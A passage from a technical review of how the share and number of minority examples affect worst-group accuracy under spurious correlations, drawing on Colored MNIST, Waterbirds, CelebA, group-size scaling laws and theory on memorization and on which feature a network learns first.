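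*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) is a better check because it gives test accuracy at three rates of disagreement between colour and label. It follows the original design but flips 20% of labels instead of 25%. Standard training scored 88.4% when colour disagreed with the label in 10% of test images, 55.0% at 50% and 21.7% at 90%.

The first and last of these scores imply 96.7% accuracy on majority examples and 13.4% on minority examples. These values predict the 55% measured at the middle rate. They also fit a network that recognizes every digit but follows colour in five out of six cases where colour and digit conflict. If the training colours kept their original rates, the minority fraction was again 15%, but the step was closer to it, at 20%. A rounded step would then produce higher minority accuracy, although the two experiments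 may also have differed in their training procedures.

A simple noise model gives a rough idea of the width of the rounded step. Suppose that a trained network's log-odds in each conflict equal the ideal value plus random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With 25% label noise, minority accuracy would be:

$$A_{\text{minority}}(m)=0.75\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log 3-\log\frac{1-m}{m}}{\sigma}\right)$$

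Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate of 8% accuracy at a minority fraction of 15% corresponds to σ ≈ 0.5. With the same σ, accuracy would be about 1% at a fraction of 10%, 22% at 20%, 51% at 30% and 68% at 40%. The jump would become an S-shaped rise as the minority fraction increases by some 30 percentage points. These figures are extrapolated from one measurement, and σ probably varies with the network, the size of the training set and the length of training.

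*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) held the colours fixed and changed the label noise, which also tests the step. Standard training relied on shape when label noise was below 10% and on colour when it was above 20%. The colours disagreed with the label in 15% of images on average, so the formula puts the switch at 15% label noise, between those two limits. The experiment supports the predicted position of the switch but doesn't show how sharp the switch is.

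Results past the step are less encouraging. Kamath and colleagues trained small networks with 10% label noise and minority fractions of 20% and 25%, where the ideal classifier follows shape. They repeated the training 100 times with random settings and tested on images whose colour disagreed with the label 90% of the time. The network with the lowest training loss did about as well on this test as a predictor that always outputs zero, which has a squared-error loss of 0.5, compared with 0.28 for the ideal predictor.

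Squared error also penalizes overconfidence, so this loss can't be converted into an accuracy. The loss does suggest that a real network can fail to use shape as well as it could, even when shape is more informative than colour. Networks can recognize the shapes. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a network trained on greyscale images scored 73.0% on the reversed-colour test, close to the 75% ceiling.

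Two other papers agree with the direction of the theory but do not trace the step. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) concludes that label noise worsens the effect of spurious correlations under standard training, as the formula predicts. It also reports that methods that handled noise better on synthetic data had no such advantage on real-world data. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), with 25% of labels flipped, test accuracy fell as the correlation between a tint and the label grew.

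### The gradual fall with ten colours

The ten-colour design has no flipped labels, so a classifier that followed shape would make no errors, while one that followed colour would get every minority example wrong. An ideal learner with enough data would therefore score 100% in every group at any minority fraction above zero. At zero, colour and shape fit the training data equally well.

Nam and colleagues measured a very different curve, both on their balanced test set and on minority examples alone.

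| Minority fraction | Minority training images | Standard training, balanced test | Standard training, minority test | Group DRO, minority test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 3,000 | 77.6 ± 0.4 | 75.2 ± 0.5 | 83.1 ± 0.4 |
| 2% | 1,200 | 62.3 ± 1.5 | 58.1 ± 1.6 | 74.3 ± 1.9 |
| 1% | 600 | 50.3 ± 0.2 | 44.8 ± 0.2 | 69.6 ± 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 35.3 ± 0.1 | 28.2 ± 1.4 | 57.1 ± 3.6 |

Under standard training, minority accuracy on Colored MNIST falls gradually. It drops by 13 points each time the minority fraction halves between 5% and 1%, and by 17 points between 1% and 0.5%. On a logarithmic axis, this is close to a straight line that steepens slightly at the end. The fall is similarly gradual on Waterbirds but slower, at 5 to 10 points per halving between 20% and 1%.

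Almost all the loss in accuracy is in the minority groups. The two test scores together imply that accuracy on majority examples, which make up a tenth of the balanced test set, stayed at nearly 100% throughout. The balanced score is therefore roughly 10 points plus nine tenths of the minority score, so it falls slightly less than the minority score does.

True worst-group accuracy would be lower than either score, because the minority score averages 90 groups. MNIST has 10,000 test images, enough for about 100 per combination of digit and colour. Even if a network were exactly 75% accurate on every minority group, the lowest of the 90 measured accuracies would be about 11 points below the average by chance. Real differences between groups would lower it further.

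Group DRO raises minority accuracy by 8 points at a minority fraction of 5% and by 29 points at 0.5%. Its curve still falls by 26 points, whereas the ideal two-colour curve with balanced weights is flat. Weighting makes rare images count more, but it doesn't add the variety of handwriting that 300 images lack.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows the effect of limited data in another variant of Colored MNIST. In this variant, the probability of each label given the image is the same in training and testing, so the best predictor for the training data is also the best for the test data. With standard training, test error fell from 47.3% with 1,000 training images to 8.2% with 60,000.

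The difficulty of the task matters too, not just the amount of data. Nam and colleagues swapped the two tasks, training a network to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue. The same strength of correlation that cut digit accuracy from 96.4% to 50.3% on a balanced test cut colour accuracy only from 100% to 99.97%. Colour is much easier for networks to learn than shape, so a curve for the colour task would have been almost flat over the same range.

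### Similar slopes at different heights

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar slope at much higher accuracy. It used BiasedMNIST, a version that colours the background instead of the digit. With standard training, accuracy on an unbiased test set was 88.9% at a minority fraction of 1%, 75.1% at 0.5% and 66.1% at 0.3%.

The 2026 network's accuracy fell by 14 points when the minority fraction dropped from 1% to 0.5%, compared with 15 points on the balanced test of Nam and colleagues. But its scores were almost 40 points higher. At 0.5%, it did nearly as well as the earlier network had at 5%, so the curve shifted toward smaller minority fractions by about a factor of ten.

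The network is one possible reason. De Moura Matos and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and is well suited to recognizing shapes. Dwivedi and colleagues note that the usual choice for the coloured-digit version is a fully connected network with three hidden layers. The position of the colour also changed, so we can't separate the two possible causes from this comparison.

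The same 2026 work also repeated Nam and colleagues' experiment on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at matching minority fractions. This dataset contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and visual distortions such as fog play the role that colour plays in Colored MNIST. Standard training scored 47.2%, 33.4%, 26.9% and 22.0% at minority fractions of 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. These results are 2 to 4 points above Nam and colleagues' results on the closer of their two versions. The gradual fall is evidently repeatable, and here it flattens at the low end as accuracy approaches the 10% that a model would score by relying on the distortion alone.

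Worst-group accuracy is far lower on a five-class version of Colored MNIST, which groups the digits into pairs and gives each pair a usual colour, with exceptions in 0.5% of images. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists a true worst-group accuracy of 0.0% for standard training, a figure taken from earlier work.

| Result at a 0.5% minority fraction | Accuracy, colour uninformative in test | Score from colour alone |
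|---|---:|---:|
| Nam and colleagues, ten coloured digits | 35.3 | 10 |
| De Moura Matos and colleagues, ten coloured backgrounds | 75.1 | 10 |
| Garg and colleagues, five coloured digit pairs | 20.1 | 20 |

The five-class network scored almost exactly what it would have by using colour alone, even though each minority group had about 13 training images, compared with about three in the ten-colour set. The training data contained usable information about shape, since group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.5% on the same benchmark.

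So models trained with the same minority fraction can rely completely on colour or answer mostly correctly. Dwivedi and colleagues compared their method only with others tested on the same version of Colored MNIST, because the versions differ so much.

### Varying the spread of colours

*Learning Not to Learn* weakens the correlation by widening the spread of shades around each digit's mean colour, so that the shades of different digits overlap.

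Varying the shade differs from flipping the colour because the unreliable images are recognizable. A flipped colour is as clear as any other, but a shade halfway between two mean colours is visibly ambiguous. A good classifier can therefore rely on colour when the shade is clear and on shape when it isn't.

The difference would remove the step even with noisy labels. If the shades in two classes are normally distributed with standard deviation τ and means a distance d apart, colour contributes x·d/τ² to the log-odds, where x is an image's shade measured from the midpoint between the means. With 25% label noise, the best classifier follows shape whenever this contribution is smaller than log 3 in absolute value.

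If colour alone gives 90% accuracy, 15% of images have shades that ambiguous. This share rises smoothly to 49% as colour's accuracy falls to 75%. With flipped colours, by contrast, the ideal classifier would use colour whenever colour and shape disagree until colour's accuracy fell to 75%, and then switch to shape all at once.

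## Is it the fraction or the number of minority examples that matters?

Both the fraction and the number of minority examples appear to matter. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell when researchers removed minority images but kept the minority fraction at 5%. It rose when they increased the fraction without adding minority images. Most curves of worst-group accuracy against minority fraction can't separate the two effects, because the number of minority examples falls with the fraction.

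### A two-by-two comparison

At constant total size, lowering the fraction from 5% to 1% also removes four fifths of the minority examples. Separating the two effects would take four training sets, for example:

| Minority fraction | 50 minority examples | 200 minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 majority, 1,000 in total | 3,800 majority, 4,000 in total |
| 20% | 200 majority, 250 in total | 800 majority, 1,000 in total |

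Each row changes the number of minority examples while keeping their fraction constant, and each column changes the fraction while keeping the number constant. A curve at constant total size compares only the two sets of 1,000 examples, which differ in both fraction and number.

The total size still has to vary within each row and column, because it equals the number of minority examples divided by the minority fraction. But adding majority examples can help distinguish the two explanations. This should not lower worst-group accuracy if only the number of minority examples matters, but it can if the fraction matters too.

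### A scaling law for group size

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the loss on a group g:

$$\text{loss}_g\approx\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p_g}}+\frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q_g}}+\delta_g$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total across all groups. The coefficient σ_g² sets the size of the part of the loss that shrinks as n_g grows, and the exponent p_g sets how fast it shrinks. τ_g² and q_g do the same for the part that shrinks as n grows. The constant δ_g is the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

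The two shrinking terms arise in a simple linear model where all groups share the same slopes but each has its own baseline. Only a group's own examples help estimate its baseline, while examples from any group help estimate the slopes. The error therefore has one part proportional to 1/n_g and another of order d/n, where d is the number of features.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets with two groups each:

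| Dataset and task | Group | σ | p | τ | q | δ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-4: moves by air or on land | Animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | 0 | – | 0.001 |
| | Vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0 | – | 0.001 |
| ISIC: malignant skin lesion or not | Age 55 and over | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0 | – | 0 |
| | Under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Goodreads: star rating of a book | History | 0.16 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
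| | Fantasy | 0.62 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Mooc: online course completed or not | Less education | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0 |
| | More education | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 or not | Women | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0 |
| | Men | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

For the CIFAR-4 photographs, where the loss is the error rate, the number of animals in the training set matters, and the total size has no visible influence. With 500 animals, the formula gives an error rate on animals of 1.9² × 500^(−0.47) + 0.001, or 19.6%, whether they are 5% of 10,000 images or 20% of 2,500. With 2,000 animals, it gives 10.2%.

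Goodreads is almost the opposite. With 2,500 history reviews among 50,000, the formula gives a loss, measured as the average error in stars, of 0.538. Replacing other reviews with history reviews until there are 10,000 history reviews lowers the loss by only 0.001. Deleting other reviews until the 2,500 history reviews make up 20% of the data raises it to 0.615, because only 12,500 reviews remain.

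The formula cannot describe harm from majority examples, because every term shrinks or stays constant as the total grows. That may suit the datasets Rolf and colleagues chose. In CIFAR-4, for example, half of the animals are birds and half are horses, so knowing that a picture shows an animal doesn't help predict the label. In Waterbirds, the background does help predict the label, and each extra majority image strengthens that correlation.

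In one of their own experiments, group and label were linked because a single source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, all 7,401 of them benign. Leaving that source out improved the model's ranking of malignant above benign lesions from the other sources, raising the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905.

The fitted values are also uncertain, as Rolf and colleagues warn. For fantasy reviews, an exponent of 0.02 means that halving the group's size raises the first term by only 1.4%. This makes the term hard to tell apart from the constant δ, which the fit estimates as zero with a standard deviation of 0.72. In another test, they used ten small pilot samples of Goodreads reviews to choose the best group share for a training set of 40,000. The recommended share ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

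### Groups that barely respond

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how far subgroup accuracy depends on a subgroup's share of the data. They started with pretrained networks and, for each attribute, built 11 training sets of the same size, with a subgroup's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share, averaging nine training runs.

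| Dataset | Attribute | Change in accuracy from 0% to 100% share (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 0.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Fixed or portable scanner | 2.6 |
| | View position | 3.4 |
| Skin images | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| | Random split | −1.0 |
| Online comments | Year | 1.3 |
| | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| | Random split | 0.8 |

These changes are for networks with every layer fine-tuned, and accuracy weights both labels equally. The random splits should show no effect, so changes of about one point on the skin images or comments may be noise. For gender in chest X-rays, a network did about as well on a subgroup absent from its fine-tuning data as on one that made up all of that data.

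Alloula and colleagues also could not reliably fit the formula of Rolf and colleagues. For one gender in the X-ray data, they estimated σ at 278 with a standard deviation of 647, and τ at about 3,000 with a standard deviation of about 14,000. A flat curve has no decline from which to estimate an exponent, so very different parameter values fit it equally well.

A straight-line fit is more stable, but it can hide a sharp bend. Slopes were about twice as steep when fitted only to shares of 0% to 10% and 90% to 100%. Most of the fall on Waterbirds occurs below 5%, within a single step of the study's grid.

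To predict which groups respond, Alloula and colleagues measured how well a pretrained network separates them. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, before the last layer assigns a label. They used total variation distance to compare the representations of two subgroups with the same label. This distance is zero if the two distributions are identical and one if they do not overlap.

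A theorem explains why separation should matter. Suppose that the distance is at most ε for each label. A last layer that labels 90% of all positive images correctly must then score within ε of 90% on the positive images in each subgroup. If two last layers, trained on different subgroup shares, have overall accuracies Acc′ and Acc″, their accuracies on subgroup a satisfy:

$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a-\mathrm{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''|$$

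With ε = 0.02 and equal overall accuracy, for example, the two can differ by at most 4 points on either subgroup. This bound requires the subgroups to have the same mix of labels, or an accuracy measure that weights the labels equally. The theorem guarantees low sensitivity when separation is low, but it does not guarantee high sensitivity when separation is high.

In the experiments, more separated groups tended to respond more, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.93 when networks were trained fully or from scratch, although each dataset had only 5 to 11 attributes. A penalty that cut the separation by about 13% reduced the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00, which is weak evidence of a causal link. For online comments, the network's initial accuracy on a subgroup and the subgroup's class imbalance also correlated strongly with sensitivity, so they could also explain it.

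A subgroup's share is not the same as the minority fraction. In one test, Alloula and colleagues coloured digits red or green at random and trained a network to classify each digit as odd or even. Accuracy hardly depended on the share of red digits, because red never predicted the label. In the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, where colour does predict the label, accuracy on the exceptions collapsed as they became rare. The red-green result therefore doesn't show that accuracy would be unaffected if red were correlated with a label.

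### Removing landbirds from Waterbirds

*Class-balanced subsetting* comes closer to separating the effect of number from that of fraction on the standard datasets. It deletes random examples from the larger class until both classes are the same size. In Waterbirds, this cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and leaves the waterbirds unchanged. Landbirds on water drop from 184 to about 56 but remain 5% of landbirds.

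LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that this lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They attribute the fall to a smaller proportion of landbirds on water. That group does drop from 3.8% to 2.5% of the whole training set, but its share of landbirds doesn't change.

On CelebA, the same operation removed only images of people who are not blond. All 1,387 images of blond men remained, and worst-group accuracy rose to 74.1%. Hill and colleagues later confirmed that subsetting was the best way to balance the classes for standard training on CelebA.

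Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) give figures for both datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tuned the training settings separately for each method and stopped training when validation performance was best.

| Training set | Minority images | Minority fraction | WGA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, full | 184 landbirds, 56 waterbirds | 5% | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
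| Waterbirds, classes balanced | About 56 landbirds, 56 waterbirds | 5% | 82.4 ± 1.7 |
| Waterbirds, groups balanced | 56 landbirds, 56 waterbirds | 50% | 89.1 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA, full | 1,387 blond men | 5.7% | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| CelebA, classes balanced | 1,387 blond men | 5.7% | 79.9 ± 3.3 |
| CelebA, groups balanced | 1,387 blond men | 50% | 85.6 ± 2.3 |

Balancing the classes by deleting images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.1 points, although the minority fraction stayed at 5%. The loss of images is a more likely cause than class balance itself, because Idrissi and colleagues also balanced the classes without deleting anything, by sampling waterbirds more often, and reached 86.1%. Class balance could have contributed by removing the network's bias towards predicting landbirds, since that bias helps it classify landbirds on water.

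Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsetting may drop the worst group altogether, but on Waterbirds this is practically impossible, although the group does shrink a great deal. A random draw of 1,113 landbirds contains 56 on water on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.

The comparison between balanced classes and balanced groups better isolates the effect of the fraction. Both training sets have about 56 images in each Waterbirds minority group, and deleting most of the majority images raised worst-group accuracy by 6.7 points. On CelebA, where both sets contain the same 1,387 images of blond men, the gain was 5.7 points. The formula in *Representation Matters* can't explain these gains, because it never predicts an improvement from removing data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) also found that discarding majority images helped on both datasets,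 even for classifiers that used only the top few features of a trained network.

The CelebA results show that a third factor, class balance, is involved. Class-balanced subsetting changes neither the number of blond men nor their share of blond people, yet it improved worst-group accuracy for LaBonte and colleagues. This is probably because training no longer rewards predicting "not blond" for ambiguous images. Idrissi and colleagues saw almost no change, perhaps because tuning and early stopping had already removed much of this bias. Their network trained on the full data scored 79.7%, well above the 74.1% that LaBonte and colleagues reached with subsetting.

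### Adding examples to one side

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ran a similar comparison by adding data. They began with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, then added only dogs, only cats, or both at a ratio of five cats to one dog. They measured average accuracy on equal numbers of cats and dogs.

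Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs, so most of the benefit came from dogs, the rarer class. The number of dogs mattered even when their fraction stayed constant.

Adding cats had only a weak effect, but the networks already weighted the two classes to compensate for their unequal sizes, and there was no spurious feature for additional cats to reinforce. The result is therefore not good evidence that a low minority fraction is harmless under standard training.

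In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) trained networks on tissue images with a colour cast in 90% of the rarer class and 10% of the more common class. The rarer class always had 100 images, while the more common class grew from 100 to 3,000. Accuracy averaged over the four groups rose, then dropped when the class ratio reached 30 to 1.

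The minority fraction stayed at 10% because a tenth of the examples in each class broke the usual link between class and colour. In the more common class, the number of these exceptions rose from 10 to 300. The early improvement is therefore consistent with the number of minority examples mattering even when their fraction is fixed, and the later drop is consistent with an effect of class imbalance. Both are changes in average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy could have moved differently.

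Hackstein and Bender also explain why having few examples is a problem in itself. If both values of an irrelevant yes-or-no feature are equally likely, the probability that all n examples of a class share the same value is 2^(1−n). Among 1,000 such independent features, about one should have the same value across 11 examples by chance, but almost certainly none would across 56.

### Limits that apply to every method

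The number of minority examples also limits what any learning method can guarantee. Chatterji and colleagues proved this for excess error, the error rate above that of the best possible classifier. When one class is rarer than the other in training, every method has at least this much excess error on some problem that meets their assumptions:

$$\text{excess error}\ge\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

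n_min is the number of examples in the rarer class, and the size of the more common class doesn't appear in the formula. For example, if dogs are the rarer class, even a learner that knows exactly what cats look like can't tell whether an ambiguous picture is more likely to be a cat or a dog unless it has seen enough dogs.

The proof assumes a single input feature between 0 and 1, whose distribution within each class changes gradually. It also assumes that test examples come equally from both classes and that each training example is labelled with its class. Under these assumptions, a simple method achieves the same rate by discarding the surplus from the larger class, dividing the feature's range into about n_min^(1/3) intervals and taking a majority vote in each.

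For groups that differ in their inputs, as the Waterbirds groups do, the bound also depends on their overlap ω, which is one minus the total variation distance between their inputs:

$$\text{excess error}\ge\frac{1}{200\,\big[(2-\omega)\,n_{\min}+\omega\,n_{\text{maj}}\big]^{1/3}}$$

Here n_min and n_maj are the sizes of the minority and majority groups. This version assumes that the same input has the same label probabilities in both groups, and that these probabilities change gradually. With no overlap, majority examples drop out of the formula. With 240 minority and 4,555 majority examples, as in Waterbirds, the two terms in the bracket are equal at an overlap of 10%.

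Whole images from the majority and minority groups in Waterbirds overlap very little, because each type of bird appears against opposite backgrounds in the two groups. But a landbird photographed on land still shows what landbirds look like, which helps a network recognize one on water. The theorem's worst case doesn't allow for such shared structure. Networks can use it, which is how they classified at least 30% of each minority group correctly without training on any minority images.

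The bounds are informative about rates but not about actual accuracies. With 56 minority examples, the first bound guarantees an excess error of only 0.04 percentage points, and halving that takes eight times as many examples. In Ghaznavi and colleagues' six versions of Waterbirds, worst-group error fell from 51.3% with 17 minority images to 15.6% with 733, which corresponds to an average exponent of 0.32. This is probably close to the first bound's exponent of one third by coincidence, because the standard rate for d input features under similar assumptions is n^(−1/(d+2)), which would be almost flat for images with thousands of pixels.

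## Does theory predict a smooth fall or a threshold?

Theory predicts thresholds in how networks learn, but mostly smooth curves for accuracy. Critical minority fractions, at which one quantity overtakes another, appear in theories about how difficult it is to memorize exceptions, how fast networks learn each feature, and how a simple spurious feature can hinder the learning of a complex core feature. Worst-group accuracy can still change gradually as the minority fraction passes such a point.

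### The cost of memorizing exceptions

An overparameterized model is large enough to reach zero training error while relying on either the spurious feature or the core feature, provided it memorizes the examples for which that feature predicts the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues argued in 2020 that training favours whichever solution requires less memorization. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples. If the core feature is noisy, a model that relies on it has to memorize a constant share of both majority and minority examples.

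They proved a version of this for a linear model. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both equal to +1 or −1. Its core value is normally distributed around y with variance σ², and its spurious value lies very close to a. It also has a vector of random noise that carries no information about the label. When this vector has many more entries than there are training examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore memorize an example by putting weight on its noise vector, which changes the prediction for that example and hardly affects any other.

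Many sets of weights w fit such data perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, trained for long enough, converges in direction to the smallest set that classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every training example } i$$

The same solution results whether or not training gives rare groups more weight, so the argument covers reweighting as well as standard training. Each memorized example adds to the squared norm ‖w‖². Two propositions compare the totals for a model that ignores the core feature and one that ignores the spurious feature:

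$$\|w_{\text{spurious only}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{core only}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

Here n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total, σ²_noise is the typical squared length of a noise vector, and the γ's are positive constants. The first inequality gives an upper bound for some spurious-only solution, and the second gives a lower bound for every core-only solution. If n_min is a small enough share of n, the model relies on the spurious feature rather than the core feature.

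Theorem 1 extends the comparison to models that use both features. It requires a minority fraction of at most 1/2001, or 0.05%, and at least 100 minority examples, so the training set must have at least 200,100 examples. It also requires a core noise variance of at least 1 and a very small standard deviation for the spurious feature, at most about 0.06 with 200,000 majority examples. Under these conditions, and with enough noise values, the worst-group error is very likely to be at least two thirds.

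Without any noise values, the model cannot memorize. Sagawa and colleagues proved that reweighted training then keeps worst-group error below one quarter when the minority fraction is exactly 1/2001, the core noise variance is 1, the spurious feature is noiseless and data is unlimited.

The fraction 1/2001 comes from the constants in the proof. The theorem guarantees failure below it but doesn't imply success above it. The 5% minority fraction in Waterbirds is 100 times too large for the theorem to apply.

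Counting the examples that each feature gets wrong, which a model relying on that feature would have to memorize, gives a rough but more useful idea of where a threshold might lie. If the core noise has variance 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples (Φ(−1), where Φ is the cumulative normal probability). The spurious feature is wrong only for the minority, so relying on it requires less memorization when the minority fraction is below about 16%. This heuristic doesn't follow from the theorem, and its result depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. The same count gives 2% for a core noise variance of 0.25 and 31% for a variance of 4.

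Counting treats all memorized examples as equally expensive and forces the model to choose one feature. Assuming exactly perpendicular noise vectors, as Sagawa and colleagues do in their proof sketches, makes it possible to drop both simplifications. An example whose margin from the two features falls short of 1 by an amount s then adds s²/σ²_noise to the squared norm. For a large training set and a noiseless spurious feature, the cheapest solution minimizes the average squared shortfall:

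$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-w_{\text{core}}\,z-w_{\text{spu}}\,b)^2\big]$$

Here z is the core value multiplied by the label, which has mean 1 and variance 1, and b is +1 for majority examples and −1 for minority examples. Using only the spurious feature costs 4m(1 − m) at minority fraction m, while using only the core feature costs 0.46. The two are equal at a minority fraction of 13%, not far from the 16% that counting suggests. But the best solution uses both features at every fraction between 0% and 50%:

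| Minority fraction | Cheaper single feature | Minority accuracy with that feature | Minority accuracy of the cheapest solution overall |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | Core | 84% | 84% |
| 30% | Core | 84% | 72% |
| 20% | Core | 84% | 61% |
| 10% | Spurious | 0% | 42% |
| 5% | Spurious | 0% | 21% |
| 2% | Spurious | 0% | 2% |
| 1% | Spurious | 0% | Under 0.1% |

In this simplified setting, the memorization argument itself predicts a smooth curve. As the minority fraction grows, the solution that minimizes the objective gradually shifts weight from one feature to the other, and its accuracy passes through about 50% at a fraction of 13%. If the model had to rely on only one feature, accuracy would instead jump by 84 points at that fraction.

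The calculated curve also differs from the measured one at small minority fractions. Calculated accuracy on minority examples is almost zero when the minority fraction is 1%, while the Waterbirds networks had at least 30% accuracy even when trained without minority images. Those networks were pretrained on photographs, and both of their features were noisy.

### Which feature the network learns first

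A different kind of threshold concerns the first moments of training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyzed an infinitely wide network, where the influence of one training example on the network's output for another stays constant throughout training. They also assumed that separate parts of the network process the core and spurious features.

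In the simplest version, every training example changes the core part's output for every other example by an amount proportional to β_c. The change is in the same direction for two examples with the same label and in opposite directions for two with different labels. The spurious part works the same way, except that its strength is β_s and the spurious attribute replaces the label.

Before training, the network's output is zero on average, so all examples push equally hard towards their own labels. In the core part, these pushes all reinforce one another. In the spurious part, minority examples push against majority ones, which leaves a net push of (1 − m) − m = 1 − 2m. The initial learning speeds are therefore:

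$$R_{\text{core}}=\frac{\beta_c}{2},\qquad R_{\text{spurious}}=\frac{\beta_s(1-2m)}{2}$$

Fazla and Hashemi write the condition for the spurious feature to be faster as β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where α is the majority fraction. Substituting α = 1 − m and solving for m gives the critical minority fraction:

$$m^*=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\beta_c}{\beta_s}\right)$$

At the start of training, the expected loss on minority examples rises if the minority fraction is below a threshold and falls if it is above. The threshold is 2.4% when the spurious feature is 1.05 times as strong as the core feature, 10% when it is 1.25 times as strong, and 25% when it is twice as strong. If the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one, there is no threshold above zero.

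This threshold describes early learning speed and is of little use for predicting final accuracy. With a strength ratio of 1.25 and a minority fraction of 5%, the margin on minority examples initially falls at a rate of 0.0625 (taking β_c as 1). But Fazla and Hashemi's formula gives an upward acceleration of about 0.065, so the fall should stop after roughly one unit of time. The core feature also determines every label in this simplified model, so if training continues until the loss approaches zero, the network must classify all minority examples correctly at any minority fraction above zero.

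Fazla and Hashemi checked the condition on artificial data with a two-weight linear model. They recorded the highest loss on minority examples and reported a change in behaviour where the condition predicts it. However, the experiment is stronger evidence that a boundary exists than that it lies exactly there. The strengths in this test multiply the inputs directly, so each one affects the output twice, by changing how fast its weight grows and by scaling the input that the weight multiplies. By the same derivation, the loss on minority examples should begin to rise when β_s²(1 − 2m) exceeds β_c², which moves the threshold from 10% to 18% at a strength ratio of 1.25.

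They also tracked a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds, using images of landbirds on land. Its response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone. This agrees with the predicted order of learning, but they tested only one minority fraction, so the result can't show where the order would reverse.

A network can rely heavily on the spurious feature at first and still learn the core feature well. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved the whole course of training for a linear classifier that receives a stream of new examples. The examples come from two clusters, and cluster membership acts as the spurious feature. The classifier approaches the spurious and core features on two timescales:

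$$T_{\text{spurious}}=\frac{1}{\eta(v+\Delta)},\qquad T_{\text{core}}=\frac{1}{\eta\Delta}$$

Here η is the learning rate, v measures how far apart the clusters are, and Δ is the variance within each cluster. In one example, with v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the spurious feature correctly classified 90% of examples, so the minority fraction was 10%. The timescale was 0.12 for the spurious feature and 20 for the correct rule, making the spurious feature about 160 times as fast. The classifier first aligned almost completely with the spurious feature, then almost perfectly with the correct rule.

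The minority fraction does not appear in either timescale, so in this model it can change only how far the classifier moves towards each feature, not how quickly the early bias fades.

### When the core feature is harder to represent

In the models so far, a single weight can capture the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a harder core feature. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself. The third number is the spurious feature, which matches the label in all but a fraction m of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

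Both layers of a two-layer network were trained, using a new batch of examples at every step. Memorizing examples does not help because the network never needs to fit the same batch twice.

The network learns the spurious feature first, and exponentially fast. Its spurious weights then grow more slowly as the network becomes more confident. If γ is the average margin that the spurious feature produces, the growth at each step is roughly proportional to:

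$$1-m-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

γ stops growing at γ* = log((1 − m)/m), where the network's confidence matches the reliability of the spurious feature. The same log-odds determine the weight of colour in the two-colour version of Colored MNIST. A large γ also suppresses the core feature, because majority examples then have almost no loss left and contribute little to further learning.

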